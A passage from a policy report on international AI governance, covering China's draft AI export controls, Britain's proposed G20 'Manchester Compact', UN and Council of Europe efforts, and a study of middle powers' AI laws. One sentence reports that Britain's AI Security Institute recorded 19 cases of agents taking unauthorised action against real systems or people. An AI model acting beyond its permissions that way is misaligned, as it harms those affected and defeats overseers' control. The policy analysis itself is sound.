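China has also proposed export controls. A draft of 16 October would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would cover running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps, and it would exempt technology that is already public. One stated aim is to prevent misuse. But export controls don't restrict what a country's own laboratories build, so they are not evidence that either side is willing to slow its AI development.

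### The Manchester Compact and the United Nations

Britain wants to turn general statements about human control into an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, for Britain's presidency of the group in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

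- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims resemble duties that already exist in California or the EU, so governments could turn them into specific commitments fairly easily. The first is harder, because nobody knows how to guarantee it for the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi expect to meet there.

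*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. G20 leaders decide by consensus, so either country could block or dilute the text, and G20 declarations do not bind states as a treaty would. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the British government plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. A British law alone would affect few frontier developers, but Britain would be more persuasive if it had already accepted the duties it wants others to adopt.

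The United Nations includes many more of the countries that a loss of control could harm. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments compare their policies. Neither can impose duties on a state. The UN could host negotiations on a treaty, such as Singapore's proposed framework convention, but the treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. If the United States and China stayed out, it would cover hardly any frontier development.

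The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, is already open for signature. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and the rest wealthy. None were from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia.

### What middle powers could do

Countries without a frontier developer are still exposed to the risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such countries had put into law and policy by 30 July 2026. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has influence through its market, region or rules. The EU counts as one of the twenty jurisdictions. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere do not count as frontier developers because outside estimates put their training compute below California's threshold.

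Schwab and colleagues read the primary texts and coded individual provisions instead of whole laws, in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain systems or uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that a country had no provision. The main counts are:

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
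| Jurisdictions with some provision in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Share of provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | Three-quarters |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that require developers by law to have models evaluated | None |

The prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They therefore tend to apply only after harm has occurred, and share the weakness of the EU's risk tiers. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find, but they can still produce useful evidence. For example, in ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

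The findings show that most of these countries have little law ready to apply to a developer whose model is out of control. The counts include duties that exist on paper, but don't measure how well countries enforce them. A country with one strict law may also protect people better than one with ten vague provisions.

Middle powers could gain influence by making access to their markets conditional on safeguards. Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts this will work. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, that enforcement against American developers is politically fragile, and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Christoph adds that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to European customers. Iradukunda, by contrast, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to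 the model itself, so changing them for each market would cost too much and the code becomes a worldwide minimum.

Both may be right about different duties. A company can easily write a risk report for one market, but it cannot limit its protection of a model's weights against theft to Europe. Conditions on market access are thus most useful for safeguards that a company must apply everywhere or not at all. A coalition could also require a developer to let outsiders check how it uses its models internally before it could sell anything to the members. This would cover dangers that arise before release.

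Countries would have much more influence over AI developers if they acted together. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 billion a year, and the developer makes $600 million a year in profit in each of five countries. If only one country required the safeguard, the developer would leave that country rather than pay for it. If all five did, the developer would pay to keep the $3 billion it makes there. The same coalition probably could not make the developer pause development, because falling behind its rivals might cost it far more than $3 billion.

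The coalition would also face pressure from the countries that host the developers. The United States has urged its allies to deregulate, and in June it showed that it could cut foreigners off from an American model overnight. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, Asia Times reported. A middle power that depends on either country for its AI may hesitate to join a coalition that country opposes.

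Some useful steps carry less risk of retaliation. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. They could adopt a common form for incident reports, give their evaluators the power to demand a response, and accept one another's test results. If the United States and China later signed an agreement, these countries could supply inspectors whom both sides might trust more than each other's.
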